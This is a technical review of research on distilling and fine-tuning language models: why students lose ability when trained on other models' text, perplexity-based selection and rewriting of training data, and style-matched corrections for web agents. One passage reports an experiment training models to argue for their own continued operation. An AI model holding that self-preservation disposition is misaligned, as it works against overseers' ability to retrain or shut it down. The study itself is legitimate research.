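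DeepSeek-R1's way of reasoning is one of several useful methods. DAPO-32B tripled its base model's AIME score while keeping a plain step-by-step style, and the chemistry student improved while it backtracked less and less. But training only on polished solutions can lower performance. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted all the exploratory steps and left only the final write-up, the student's average fell to 49.5 percent, below its score before training. Training on ordinary chat text can also lower math performance.

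To measure reasoning style separately from wording, an evaluator could compare sequences of step types. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed suitable labels in *Reasoning Scaffolding*, where they trained students to predict the type of the next step. They split each trace into steps, used keywords to assign each step one of seven types, such as contrast, elaboration or conclusion, and had a strong language model correct the labels. An evaluator could label answers from the teacher, the student and a control model in the same way, then compare how often one type follows another. A student would then count as resembling a teacher that checks its results if it also checks its own, even in different words, but not if it only writes "Wait" without reconsidering anything.

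## When a borrowed style lowers performance

Training on another model's everyday chat answers can make a student worse at mathematics. In experiments published in May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several students, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, on other models' answers to Alpaca, a public collection of general requests. The teachers ranged from Llama-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests.

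| Test | What it requires | After training on a teacher's chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a word limit | Scores mostly held |
| MMLU | Choosing an answer to a knowledge question, in one token | Scores mostly held |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | Much lower for some students |
| Olympiads | Harder competition mathematics | Much lower for some students |

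The losses varied widely with the choice of student and teacher. Within MATH500, they were larger on harder problems, which suggests that the damage grows with the amount of reasoning a problem needs. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference.

### A weaker teacher

The Qwen students got worse even after training on answers by Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both of which are stronger than they are, so copying a weaker teacher's ability does not seem to explain all of the drop in performance. Students might still copy their teacher's level of ability to some extent, since even ordinary chat answers give some clues to it. The researchers fitted a line relating each student's drop to the gap between its score and its teacher's. The line predicts no drop only when the teacher is about 13 points ahead, and a substantial drop when the two are equally good. The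 fit depended mostly on the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and tend to harm other models when used as teachers. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

Other studies also find that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied material. The student of Kimi K3, the strongest teacher, scored lowest, although Kimi K3 itself scored 27.0. That student had picked up roughly the length of Kimi K3's reasoning (a median of 4,109 tokens, against 3,764 for Kimi K3) but not its performance.

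Such results may also have causes other than style. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares teacher models on command-line tasks, using 8,100 successful attempts by each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but produced the weakest training data. The paper's preferred explanation is how well the recorded steps are grounded in the computer's responses.

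### High-perplexity text

In the May experiments, the perplexity of the teacher's answers under the untuned student only weakly predicted how much the student's performance fell. Text that is improbable under the student produces large updates, which might damage unrelated abilities, but if this explained the drop, perplexity should have predicted it better. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher also had higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm.

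One reason may be the writer's entropy, which raises perplexity but can't be reduced by training. A three-digit number drawn uniformly from 900 possibilities has a surprisal of 6.8 nats even under a model that matches the distribution exactly, so a list of arbitrary numbers may have high perplexity and still give the student little to learn. The number lists are strong evidence against raw perplexity as the cause, but a large divergence from the student's usual writing could still lower performance.

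Some later results do link the damage to surprisal. De la Fuente and Conmy had four models rewrite the same answers and trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on each version. The answers taught these copies either to show concern for animals or to argue for their own continued operation. The table gives percentage accuracy on GPQA, the test of difficult science questions.

| Who rewrote the answers | Animal welfare | Self-preservation |
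|---|---|---|
| The student | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 to 60.4 across both experiments | |
| No training | 72.7 to 74.2 across both experiments | |

These results were ordered by the rewrites' average surprisal under the student. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B's GPQA score fell from about 70 to 48 percent after training on text by Claude Opus. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded from the loss the 5 percent of tokens with the highest surprisal under the untuned student, the score was 63.3 percent. The benefit was smaller when they trained all the weights: the score was 56.6 percent with those tokens excluded and 50.5 percent with them included.

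Perplexity may be more informative when the texts have the same content and differ mainly in who wrote them. Even then, a teacher from another family differs from the student in many ways besides surprisal, so de la Fuente and Conmy call their comparison observational. They also found no clear extra drop in performance from off-model text on MMLU or on a set of 400 mathematics problems, where fine-tuning lowered performance by a similar amount whoever wrote the text.

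### Noise in the weights

The May researchers also tested whether fine-tuning acts like random noise, which would make the student worse at everything. They trained each student on an equal mix of its own answers and a teacher's, with a label in the prompt marking the student's own answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. The students kept their ability in mode A and lost it only in mode B. The weights are the same in both modes, so general damage should have appeared in both.

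Half of the training text in this test was the student's own, and such text can restore lost ability. The test therefore shows that the loss can be confined to one context, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of off-model text alone. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, two Qwen students showed the same separation, but Llama-70B got worse in both modes. They suggest that Llama-70B may not reliably distinguish its own answers from those of its teacher, Llama-8B, but this wouldn't explain why the separation failed only when they trained all the weights.

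### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The May researchers favour the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's reasoning style and reasons badly in it. The student's developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning in its own style, so it has had little practice with another. The researchers consider each piece of evidence for this explanation weak by itself but find the combination convincing.

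Students trained on Llama-8B's answers usually recovered their mathematics scores after a little training on their own earlier chat answers. A small amount of chat data could hardly have retaught the mathematics, so most of the ability must still have been there. It is less certain that reasoning style had suppressed it, because training on a student's old answers also restores its usual length and formatting.

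De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether it matters who writes the additional text by mixing 2,956 answers to general prompts into the Claude-written training set for Qwen3-32B. The trained model scored 71.7 percent on GPQA, about the same as before training, when Qwen3-32B had written those answers, but only 38.9 percent when Claude Sonnet had answered the same prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large enough to show that not all general examples prevent the drop in score.

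**Prefilled openings.** If the ability is still there, starting an answer in the student's old style should help the student use it. The researchers tested this on a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers. When it continued from the openings of solutions written before that training, its performance improved. An opening can also contain part of the solution, so they gave the same openings to Llama models, which improved much more slowly. However, Qwen might simply be better at mathematics, and so better able to finish a half-written solution in any style.

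Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The researchers trained both models on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on. As the style explanation predicts, these models lost less ability than students whose reasoning had changed.

This protection may depend on how the training examples mark missing reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on examples without reasoning traces can quickly stop a model from producing complete traces, and that the severity depends strongly on how the examples mark the absence. The problem was largely invisible in scores based on final answers.

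Training on a teacher's final answers can also lower performance. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 answers to programming problems, with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. They varied which model wrote the reasoning and which wrote the final answer. The table gives percent accuracy on two programming tests and the 2024 AIME.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
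|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 74.8 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Teacher throughout | 41.3 | 8.7 | 76.9 |

On LiveCodeBench-V5, the teacher's final answers did more harm than its reasoning. This doesn't contradict the result for chat answers, because the final answer in programming contains the program itself, but it shows that protecting the reasoning isn't always enough. The losses were concentrated in programming, the subject of the training text, and the AIME score hardly changed. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in style and report gains when the student wrote the stylistic parts of the training text.

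In a control experiment, student models trained on their own answers in pirate language kept almost all of their mathematical ability. This suggests that odd wording does little harm if the student wrote the underlying reasoning. The researchers didn't combine pirate wording with another model's reasoning, which would have separated the effects of wording and reasoning more directly.

**Prompts that show the teacher's style.** During training, the researchers put ten answers from the teacher, Llama-8B, in the prompt, then removed them for the test. With the examples present, the student can learn to link the style to the prompt, which makes it less likely to adopt the style everywhere. This reduced the performance loss for Qwen-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but was less effective for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Using ten of Qwen-30B's answers instead never prevented the loss, so the examples had to come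 from the teacher.

### Where the style explanation falls short

After full-weight training, on-model text restored all of Qwen's performance but not all of Llama-70B's. The researchers also gave Qwen-30B up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem and counted it as solved if any succeeded. More attempts narrowed the gap between the trained and untuned versions without closing it. If the borrowed style only made good solutions rarer, we would expect the gap to keep shrinking with more attempts, but 64 may be too few to tell. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems restored performance in some cases but not others.

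In the argument, the number lists serve as evidence against perplexity and, because they contain no reasoning to imitate, as evidence for style. They may also have done less harm because they changed the student less overall. This could also explain a result one of the researchers mentioned later, that training on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, caused no loss of ability. That training also failed to teach a Qwen model to talk like a pirate, so it may have been harmless because the student learned little from it.

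Together, the results are good evidence that much of the lost ability is still available and that the student's own writing helps restore it. They don't show which part of the teacher's style caused the loss. Short answers, different formatting and fewer checks could each lower a mathematics score, and the experiments mostly changed them at the same time.

### Losses from a model's own text

Fine-tuning can lower a model's scores even when it doesn't introduce another model's style. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on answers sampled from the model itself, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate.

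In theory, a model should learn nothing from its own samples. If answers $y$ come from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. But each update uses a finite batch. If a model opens with "Certainly" half the time, a batch of ten answers might contain seven such openings, and training on it makes the word more likely. The remaining answers then come from a slightly different model than the one in training. Thinking Machines suggests that such differences accumulate until the training is effectively off-policy.

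In the May experiments, by contrast, students trained on their own answers lost little or nothing, and it is unclear which difference between the two studies explains this. The off-model students also declined more in mathematics than in instruction-following, whereas instruction-following was the ability that fell in the Thinking Machines experiment. Drift from self-training could therefore explain part of the off-model loss, but probably not all of it.

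Training a model on its own text can also do more harm when the prompt for that text included extra help, such as a solution. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write training solutions after seeing the teacher's answer. Training on these lowered its score from 55.1 to 51.5 percent on LiveCodeBench-V5 and from 76.7 to 72.0 percent on the 2024 AIME. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied on-policy training in which the teacher is the same model with a solution in its prompt. This training lowered the performance of Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models on long reasoning traces. As Pan and colleagues observed, seeing a solution makes a model's writing shorter and more assertive, so even its own text can differ from its ordinary reasoning.

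On-policy distillation from a saved copy of the student can reverse some losses. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, and its IFEval score fell from 85 to 45 percent. When Qwen3-8B's own chat answers made up 30 percent of the training text, the score fell only to 79 percent. Further training with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the score to 83 percent, and the model kept its knowledge of the documents.

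### Scores that fall and then recover

An evaluator can also mistake a temporary drop in performance early in training for lasting damage. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions that Qwen3-32B had generated with long reasoning traces. They tested it throughout eight passes over the data, or 640 updates. The table gives averages over three training runs.

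| Updates | MATH500 (percent) | GPQA (percent) | IFEval (percent) | Tokens per IFEval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

After 20 updates, the student wrote far longer answers and did worse on all three tests. Most of its IFEval answers must have come close to the 32,768-token limit. The student seems to have learned to keep reasoning before it learned to reach a conclusion. An evaluator who stopped after one pass, at 80 updates, would have concluded that training on mathematics harms instruction-following.

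Recovery depended on the student and the training text. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed little or no gain even late in training. Short human-written solutions of mixed quality also led to little or no recovery. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, recovered on mathematics, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 percent and ended at 42.3.

These students were base models, not yet tuned for chat, so they had no trained reasoning style to lose. Longer training did not help Huang and colleagues' student, which had already learned to reason. It trained for up to nine passes over 80,000 examples, or about 5,600 updates, and still lost more than half of its OJBench score. The May students trained on general chat, and more of it would not obviously teach them to solve Olympiad problems.

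The learning rate also complicates the comparison. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability, though it doesn't eliminate it in every case. In Ren and colleagues' one-pass experiment, a learning rate five times smaller made this loss worse, with an IFEval score of 40.5 percent instead of 54.3. The smaller rate probably left the student nearer the bottom of the dip. Reducing the learning rate may therefore protect an existing ability but delay recovery when the student is still learning to use long reasoning.

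### Diagnosing a student that got worse

1. Test the untuned and trained students on the same questions with identical settings and a generous token limit. Include a test with short answers and one that needs long reasoning.
2. Count unfinished answers and missing reasoning traces separately from wrong answers. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with Sonnet-written additions, only 52.5 percent of answers were complete. About 74 percent of those were correct, which looks healthy, but trained students tend to finish the easier questions. Compare both students on the questions the trained one finished.
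3. Plot scores and answer lengths for saved checkpoints. If accuracy fell when answers suddenly became longer, continue training on correct solutions and check whether both recover.
4. Train another copy on the untuned student's own answers to the same prompts. If it loses as much, the cause is probably fine-tuning itself, and the learning rate is the first setting to vary.
5. Start the trained student's answers with a short opening by the untuned student. Give an unrelated model the same openings to estimate how much they reveal about the solution.
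6. Train one copy of the damaged student briefly on its old answers to general prompts, and another on a different model's answers to those prompts. If only the old answers restore the score, a borrowed style is the likely cause.
7. If neither works, check the training answers for errors and allow the student many attempts at each problem. A student that still fails may have lost more than its style.

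## Choosing and rewriting training text by its perplexity

Developers can also use perplexity to predict how useful candidate answers will be for training. They score the answers under the untuned student, then keep, discard or rewrite them. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the model, which is far less compute than training a student on it and testing the result. Most of these methods assume that a student learns best from text it already finds fairly probable. The evidence partly supports this, but a student may have little left to learn from text it already predicts well.

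### Human answers and model answers

Student models often learn reasoning tasks better from a strong model's answers than from people's. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) investigated why in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They trained chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B on answers to the same questions, usually 1,000 of them, written by humans, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. On algebra problems, Mistral-7B reached 20.6 percent accuracy after training on human solutions and 30.2 percent after GPT-4's. The gap was wider on GSM8K, a set of school word problems not used in this training. Mistral-7B scored 41.3 percent on it before training, 26.4 percent after training on the human algebra solutions and 55.3 percent after GPT-4's. Llama 2 gained less. For both students, GPT-4's and Claude's answers had much lower perplexity than the human ones.

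Models also tend to write out more steps, so Ren and colleagues tested whether the extra detail explained the advantage. They asked GPT-4 for longer step-by-step solutions to the algebra problems, and these averaged 452 tokens instead of 329. Mistral-7B's accuracy was only 23.9 percent after training on these solutions and 22.3 percent after training on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded in detail, so detail alone doesn't explain the advantage.

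To test perplexity more directly, they had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into two sets, one with lower perplexity under the student and one with higher. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy in percent, with the perplexity of the training answers in brackets.

| Writer and subject | Lower-perplexity set | Higher-perplexity set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, word problems | 60.0 (2.20) | 54.7 (5.58) |
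| GPT-4, algebra | 30.3 (2.10) | 23.1 (4.66) |
| Claude, word problems | 58.6 (2.36) | 49.4 (5.96) |
| Claude, algebra | 27.7 (2.24) | 21.8 (8.98) |

The lower-perplexity set gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, although one difference was only 0.1 points. The comparisons also covered Llama 2 and a test of common sense. Ren and colleagues conclude that familiar style helps, since the two sets have the same meaning. But the lower-perplexity Claude sets gave the same accuracies as Claude's original answers in all six cases, so they probably were the original answers. If so, the test compares originals with paraphrases, and a paraphrase can be clumsier or less exact as well as less familiar.

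Two further experiments brought the training text closer to the student's own writing. In the first, Mistral-7B rewrote the human answers itself, and a program kept only the rewrites with a correct result. Accuracy on the word problems rose from 43.4 to 51.0 percent, even though the filter removed 26 percent of the examples. In algebra, only 24 percent of the rewrites passed. Training on those gave 19.6 percent accuracy, compared with 17.4 percent for the human answers to the same problems. In the second experiment, GPT-4 corrected Mistral-7B's own attempts with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own answers and had a lower average perplexity (2.47, against 3.81). GPT-4 often failed to correct the attempts fully, yet training on them gave slightly better results than training on its own answers in algebra (31.4 percent) and only slightly worse ones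 on the word problems (56.2 percent, against 59.7).

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, kept the human answers but excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5 under the student, meaning a probability below 0.4. This excluded about 20 to 24 percent of the tokens. When Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on every token of human solutions to programming problems, its score on that task fell by 2 percent of its original value, and its scores on other tasks fell by an average of 35 percent. With the high-perplexity tokens excluded, its programming score rose by 3 percent and its scores on other tasks barely fell. This method avoids the paraphrase problem because it leaves the text unchanged.

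However, ordinary training on the human answers lowered the target score in all four main experiments. The students in these experiments could already do the tasks reasonably well, so the surprising tokens may have contained little they needed. Excluding the most surprising 5 percent of tokens, as De la Fuente and Conmy did, also protected an ability the student already had.

### Selecting the most probable answer

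When a developer has several answers to a prompt, they can train the student model on the one it was most likely to write. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, call this method GRAPE. In their first experiment, six models answered about 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a filter removed answers with wrong results. Students trained on answers selected by GRAPE scored 2.7 to 13.8 points higher than students trained only on answers by Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest of the six.

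A second experiment used 350,000 prompts from public training sets, each with at least two answers. The table shows average scores across chat, knowledge, reasoning and programming tests.

| Answers used for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All answers, about three times as many | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

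(The published table labels the first row "Highest", which must refer to perplexity.) All three students scored highest when trained on the most probable answers and lowest when trained on the least probable. The prompts were the same each time, so the method isn't just choosing easy questions, but it could still be choosing models that write better answers. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by sampling ten answers per prompt from a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, and selecting from those. The resulting student won 28.1 percent of comparisons on a chat test that corrects for length, compared with 25.8 percent for a student trained on an existing set of Qwen2.5-72B's answers.

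A student model can score worse after training on text much like its own, even though it assigns such text high probability. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 for the original training set. They attribute the drop to less varied solutions.

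GRAPE's advantage also depends on the task. In Liu and colleagues' tests on long reasoning traces, selecting text rich in teacher sentences worked better than GRAPE.

### Summaries of court decisions

In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (August 2026) compared human and model writers on a task with no single right answer. They trained Qwen3 student models of four sizes on summaries of 1,000 Canadian court decisions. Legal experts, GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-14B had written the summaries. A verifier model checked what percentage of the important facts and arguments each student's new summaries covered. The table gives this percentage, and its last row gives the range of median perplexities under the four untuned students.

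| Student | Untuned | Experts' summaries | GPT-5-mini's summaries | Qwen3-14B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.8 | 59.9 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| 1.7B | 52.2 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
| 4B | 63.1 | 57.1 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| 8B | 65.8 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| Perplexity | | 34.1–76.5 | 13.6–28.8 | 9.7–19.3 |

For the three larger students, the order of the perplexities matched the order of the results. The smallest student was an exception, learning more from the experts than from GPT-5-mini. The two teachers scored almost the same on the task themselves (74.2 percent for GPT-5-mini and 73.8 for Qwen3-14B), so their scores don't explain the stronger results with Qwen3-14B's summaries.

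The perplexity of Qwen3-14B's summaries fell from 19.3 under the 0.6B student to 9.7 under the 8B one. Elaraby and colleagues take this as a sign that larger students in the same family are closer to the teacher. But a larger model usually predicts any text better. If the high and low ends of the ranges for GPT-5-mini's and the experts' summaries also come from the smallest and largest students, their perplexity roughly halved too, and the fall is not specific to Qwen3-14B. Comparing writers under the same student is more informative than comparing students.

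Elaraby and colleagues call their perplexity analysis correlational and say a full explanation would need to control for the teachers' quality and for how closely the teachers' summaries match the experts' in wording and meaning. They also found that a teacher's summaries can help a student from a different model family. Llama-3.2-3B's coverage rose from 69.1 to 74.6 percent after training on Qwen3-14B's summaries and fell to 48.2 percent after training on the experts'. The expert summaries may also have been hard to learn from for reasons other than style, such as what lawyers choose to leave out.

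### Correcting a web agent in its own style

Selection can only choose among existing answers. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) instead has the teacher write its corrections in the student's style. Its method, WebKD, trains small models to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering three products from a shop and reporting the confirmation codes. At every step, the student writes its thoughts, a plan, the number of the current plan step, a note to remember, and one command, such as a click, which is the only part that affects the website.

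The student first learns from successful attempts by the teacher, GPT-5.5, and then tries the training tasks itself. For each failed attempt, GPT-5.5 finds the earliest mistake and rewrites the student's responses from that step onward. The program replays the student's original commands, not the corrected ones, so the corrections always apply to pages the student reached.

**The perplexity premium.** The corrections are much less probable under the student than its own text. Let $h$ be what the student saw at a step, $y$ its own response, $y^*$ the corrected response and $p$ the probabilities of the student after the first stage of training. Ishmam and Marino define the premium as

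$$\Pi(y^*, y) = -\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i \log p(y^*_i \mid h, y^*_{<i}) + \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h, y_{<i}).$$

The premium is the log perplexity of the correction minus the log perplexity of the student's own response. If the perplexities are 6 and 1.5, the premium is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats per token. Subtracting the student's own log perplexity cancels some of the effect of the task's difficulty. However, the student's responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.01, so they are unusually predictable, which makes the premium larger than it would be at temperature 1. This affects all corrections alike, so the premiums of two kinds of correction can still be compared.

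Perplexity on the teacher's reasoning could be up to ten times as high as on the student's own, but the commands stayed much closer to what the student would write. There are many ways to word a thought or lay out a plan, while a command has a fixed format and often only one sensible target. In one published example, the student had just bought a bottle of juice. GPT-5.5 rewrote the student's nested plan as a flat list of eight steps, but the command was a single instruction to return to the shop's page.

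Commands are also short, totaling about 5,200 tokens in the final training set, compared with 44,600 tokens of thoughts, plans and notes. If both had the same perplexity, the commands would account for 10 percent of the combined loss. If the perplexity were 1.5 for the commands and 4 for the reasoning, the commands' share would drop to about 3 percent. Nearly all of the loss in ordinary SFT would then come from how the teacher explains its decisions rather than from the decisions themselves.

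**Rewriting in the student's style.** To lower the premium, the prompt to GPT-5.5 includes three examples of the student's writing from successful attempts at other tasks, with the commands removed. It instructs GPT-5.5 to match their tone, length, level of detail and way of writing plans without changing its decision. In the shop example, the corrected response uses the nested plan again but has the same command as before.

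**Weighting the reasoning.** Some of the premium remains, so the training also gives more weight to the reasoning that supports the command. For each sentence or line $s$, the program deletes it and measures how the student's probability of the corrected command $a^*$ changes:

$$\Delta_s = \log p(a^* \mid \text{all the reasoning}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{the reasoning without } s).$$

If the probability is 0.6 with the sentence and 0.2 without it, $\Delta_s$ is 1.10. If deleting the sentence only lowers the probability to 0.58, $\Delta_s$ is 0.03. The program ranks the sentences within a step and gives them weights from 0.1 to 1, while the command always has weight 1. In the shop example, a sentence repeating the confirmation code has a weight of 0.1, and one about returning to the search page has 0.9. Deleting one sentence at a time can undervalue two sentences that give the same reason,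 because one remains when the other is deleted. A further penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to what the student would have written before the corrections, but does not apply to the command.

On 103 tasks, Qwen3.5-4B trained with WebKD succeeded on 41.1 percent, 10.7 points more than with the strongest alternative. The gains were 8.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B (to 34.6 percent) and 5.5 points for Gemma 4 E4B (to 39.8 percent). GPT-5.5 itself succeeded on 70.9 percent. On versions of the websites that the students had not trained on, the gains were between 3.0 and 10.6 points. The corrections came from only 15 failed attempts, which produced 392 training examples.

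### How much the style rewriting contributes

Ishmam and Marino also varied who corrected the Qwen3.5-4B student's mistakes and in whose style, with the weighting and the penalty unchanged.

| Source of the correction | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Teacher takes over and finishes the task | 17.5 |
| Student corrects itself | 24.3 |
| Teacher corrects, then the student rewrites the correction | 25.9 |
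| Teacher corrects in its own style | 33.0 |
| Teacher corrects in the student's style | 41.1 |

Writing in the student's style added 8.1 points. The two scores being compared each have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points if the errors are independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With the style-matched corrections, ordinary SFT reached 36.3 percent, and the weighting and penalty together added 4.8 points. The style rewriting therefore seems to contribute more than the special training objective, although their effects may overlap.

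The rewriting may also have changed more than wording. The examples showed GPT-5.5 how the student divides up a plan, which is part of the student's reasoning style. They might also have influenced some decisions despite the instruction. The student's own style was already partly GPT-5.5's, since the student had first trained on GPT-5.5's successful attempts. A useful control would give GPT-5.5 examples by a third model with plans of the same length and layout. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from the format and not from familiarity.

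Low surprisal isn't enough either. When the student rewrote the teacher's corrections, the text should have been familiar to it, but the success rate fell to 25.9 percent, probably because the student damaged the reasoning. The quality of the corrections mattered a great deal. With the same style examples, corrections by Claude Opus 5 gave a success rate of 33.3 percent, while those by the smaller Qwen3.8-27B gave 26.9 percent, even though it comes from the student's own family.

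Reducing the weight of surprising tokens lowered the web agent's success rate from 36.3 to 33.0 percent without the penalty and made no difference with it. Wu and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their students already knew the tasks, whereas the web agent had just failed and needed to learn from the surprising parts of the correction.

### Familiar text can teach too little

The results conflict less than they seem to, because high surprisal can come from new content, foreign style or noise. If all the candidate answers reach the same correct result by similar steps, the extra surprisal comes mostly from style and noise, so choosing the most probable answer makes sense. But if some answers contain a method the student doesn't know, choosing the most probable answer tends to remove them. This may also be why the perplexity of a teacher's chat answers only weakly predicted how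 much damage they did, since perplexity combines useful and harmful surprisal.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows the tradeoff across 11 teachers and five base models as students. Each teacher wrote long solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for six of the teachers with Qwen2.5-7B as the student, ordered by the solutions' average surprisal before training.

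| Teacher | Average surprisal | Student's accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The best results are in the middle. Across the five students, average surprisal had a rank correlation of 0.49 with accuracy after training. Yang and colleagues propose a measure that also uses each token's rank, its position when the student's possible next tokens are listed from most to least probable. The rank-surprisal ratio of a solution is

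$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\mathrm{rank}_t,\ 100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t},$$

and lower values are better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's third choice contributes a rank of 3 and a surprisal of 2.3, a ratio of 1.3. A token with a probability of 0.001 in 60th place has a ratio of 8.7. The measure favours text that the student would rarely write but that is still among its leading options.

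The ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.86. When the researchers used it to choose one of 33 solutions to each problem, students scored 6.4 to 8.4 points higher than with a random choice. Choosing the solution with the lowest surprisal changed the score by between −0.6 and 3.2 points. The ratio's gains are large, but it has no theoretical derivation, and the researchers tested it mainly on mathematics. The correlation also depends on the cap on ranks, dropping to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and 0.82 with a cap of 500.

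Two other methods try to separate useful surprises from useless ones. *MI-Distillation* (2026) scores how much of the information in a solution the student can learn. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the rate at which the student's loss falls during training. That measure could help with arbitrary numbers, whose surprisal stays high however long the student trains on them. It doesn't separate style from content, though, because a student can quickly learn a teacher's usual opening.

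### Inspecting the surprising tokens

A developer should check which tokens are surprising before discarding or rewriting an answer. They should rewrite surprising wording, keep surprising content that is correct, and fix or remove errors.

| What is surprising | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | The student's preferred token would leave the meaning and the result unchanged | Rewrite it in the student's style |
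| A new fact, step or decision | Replacing it changes the result or removes a reason for it | Keep it, and give it full weight in training |
| An error or damaged text | It conflicts with the question, the source or a correct calculation | Correct it or drop the answer |
| An arbitrary choice | Many other tokens would have been equally good, as in a list of random numbers | Leave it out of the loss unless the exact choice matters |

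A developer can score about 50 answers under the untuned student, list the ten most surprising tokens in each, and read them in context. The list should give each token's surprisal and the student's entropy at that position. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that tokens at high-entropy positions were mostly abstract verbs, general nouns and words that connect steps of reasoning. Where the student was confident but the training text had a different, improbable token, that token was often a specific name, rare knowledge or noise. The paper treats such conflicts as a main cause of forgetting, but they can also come from facts the developer wants to teach.

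No single score is enough to decide which tokens to keep. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.98, but the training text contains the student's second choice, which has a probability of 0.01. The rank-surprisal ratio is 0.43, which looks excellent, while an entropy-based method would treat the token as a conflict and reduce its weight. Neither method can tell whether the token corrects a mistake in the student's arithmetic and should stay, or is a typing error and should be removed.

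Wording is the safest thing to rewrite, but rewriting can introduce errors, so every rewritten answer needs checking again. Removing rewrites that fail the check also changes the training set. Only 24 percent of Mistral-7B's algebra rewrites passed, and the remaining problems were probably easier than the original set. A fair test therefore compares rewritten and original answers to the same problems, as Ren and colleagues did. A test of selecting text by perplexity should compare it with a random selection of the same size and a selection matched for length.

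## Identifying the teacher from the student's text

An outside evaluator often has a trained student model, its answers and a list of models that might have written its training text. The evaluator must identify which model wrote it, or conclude that none of them fits. If the student calls itself Claude or GPT, that is only weak evidence, so the evaluator has to rely on how the student writes.

### Perplexity and parts of speech

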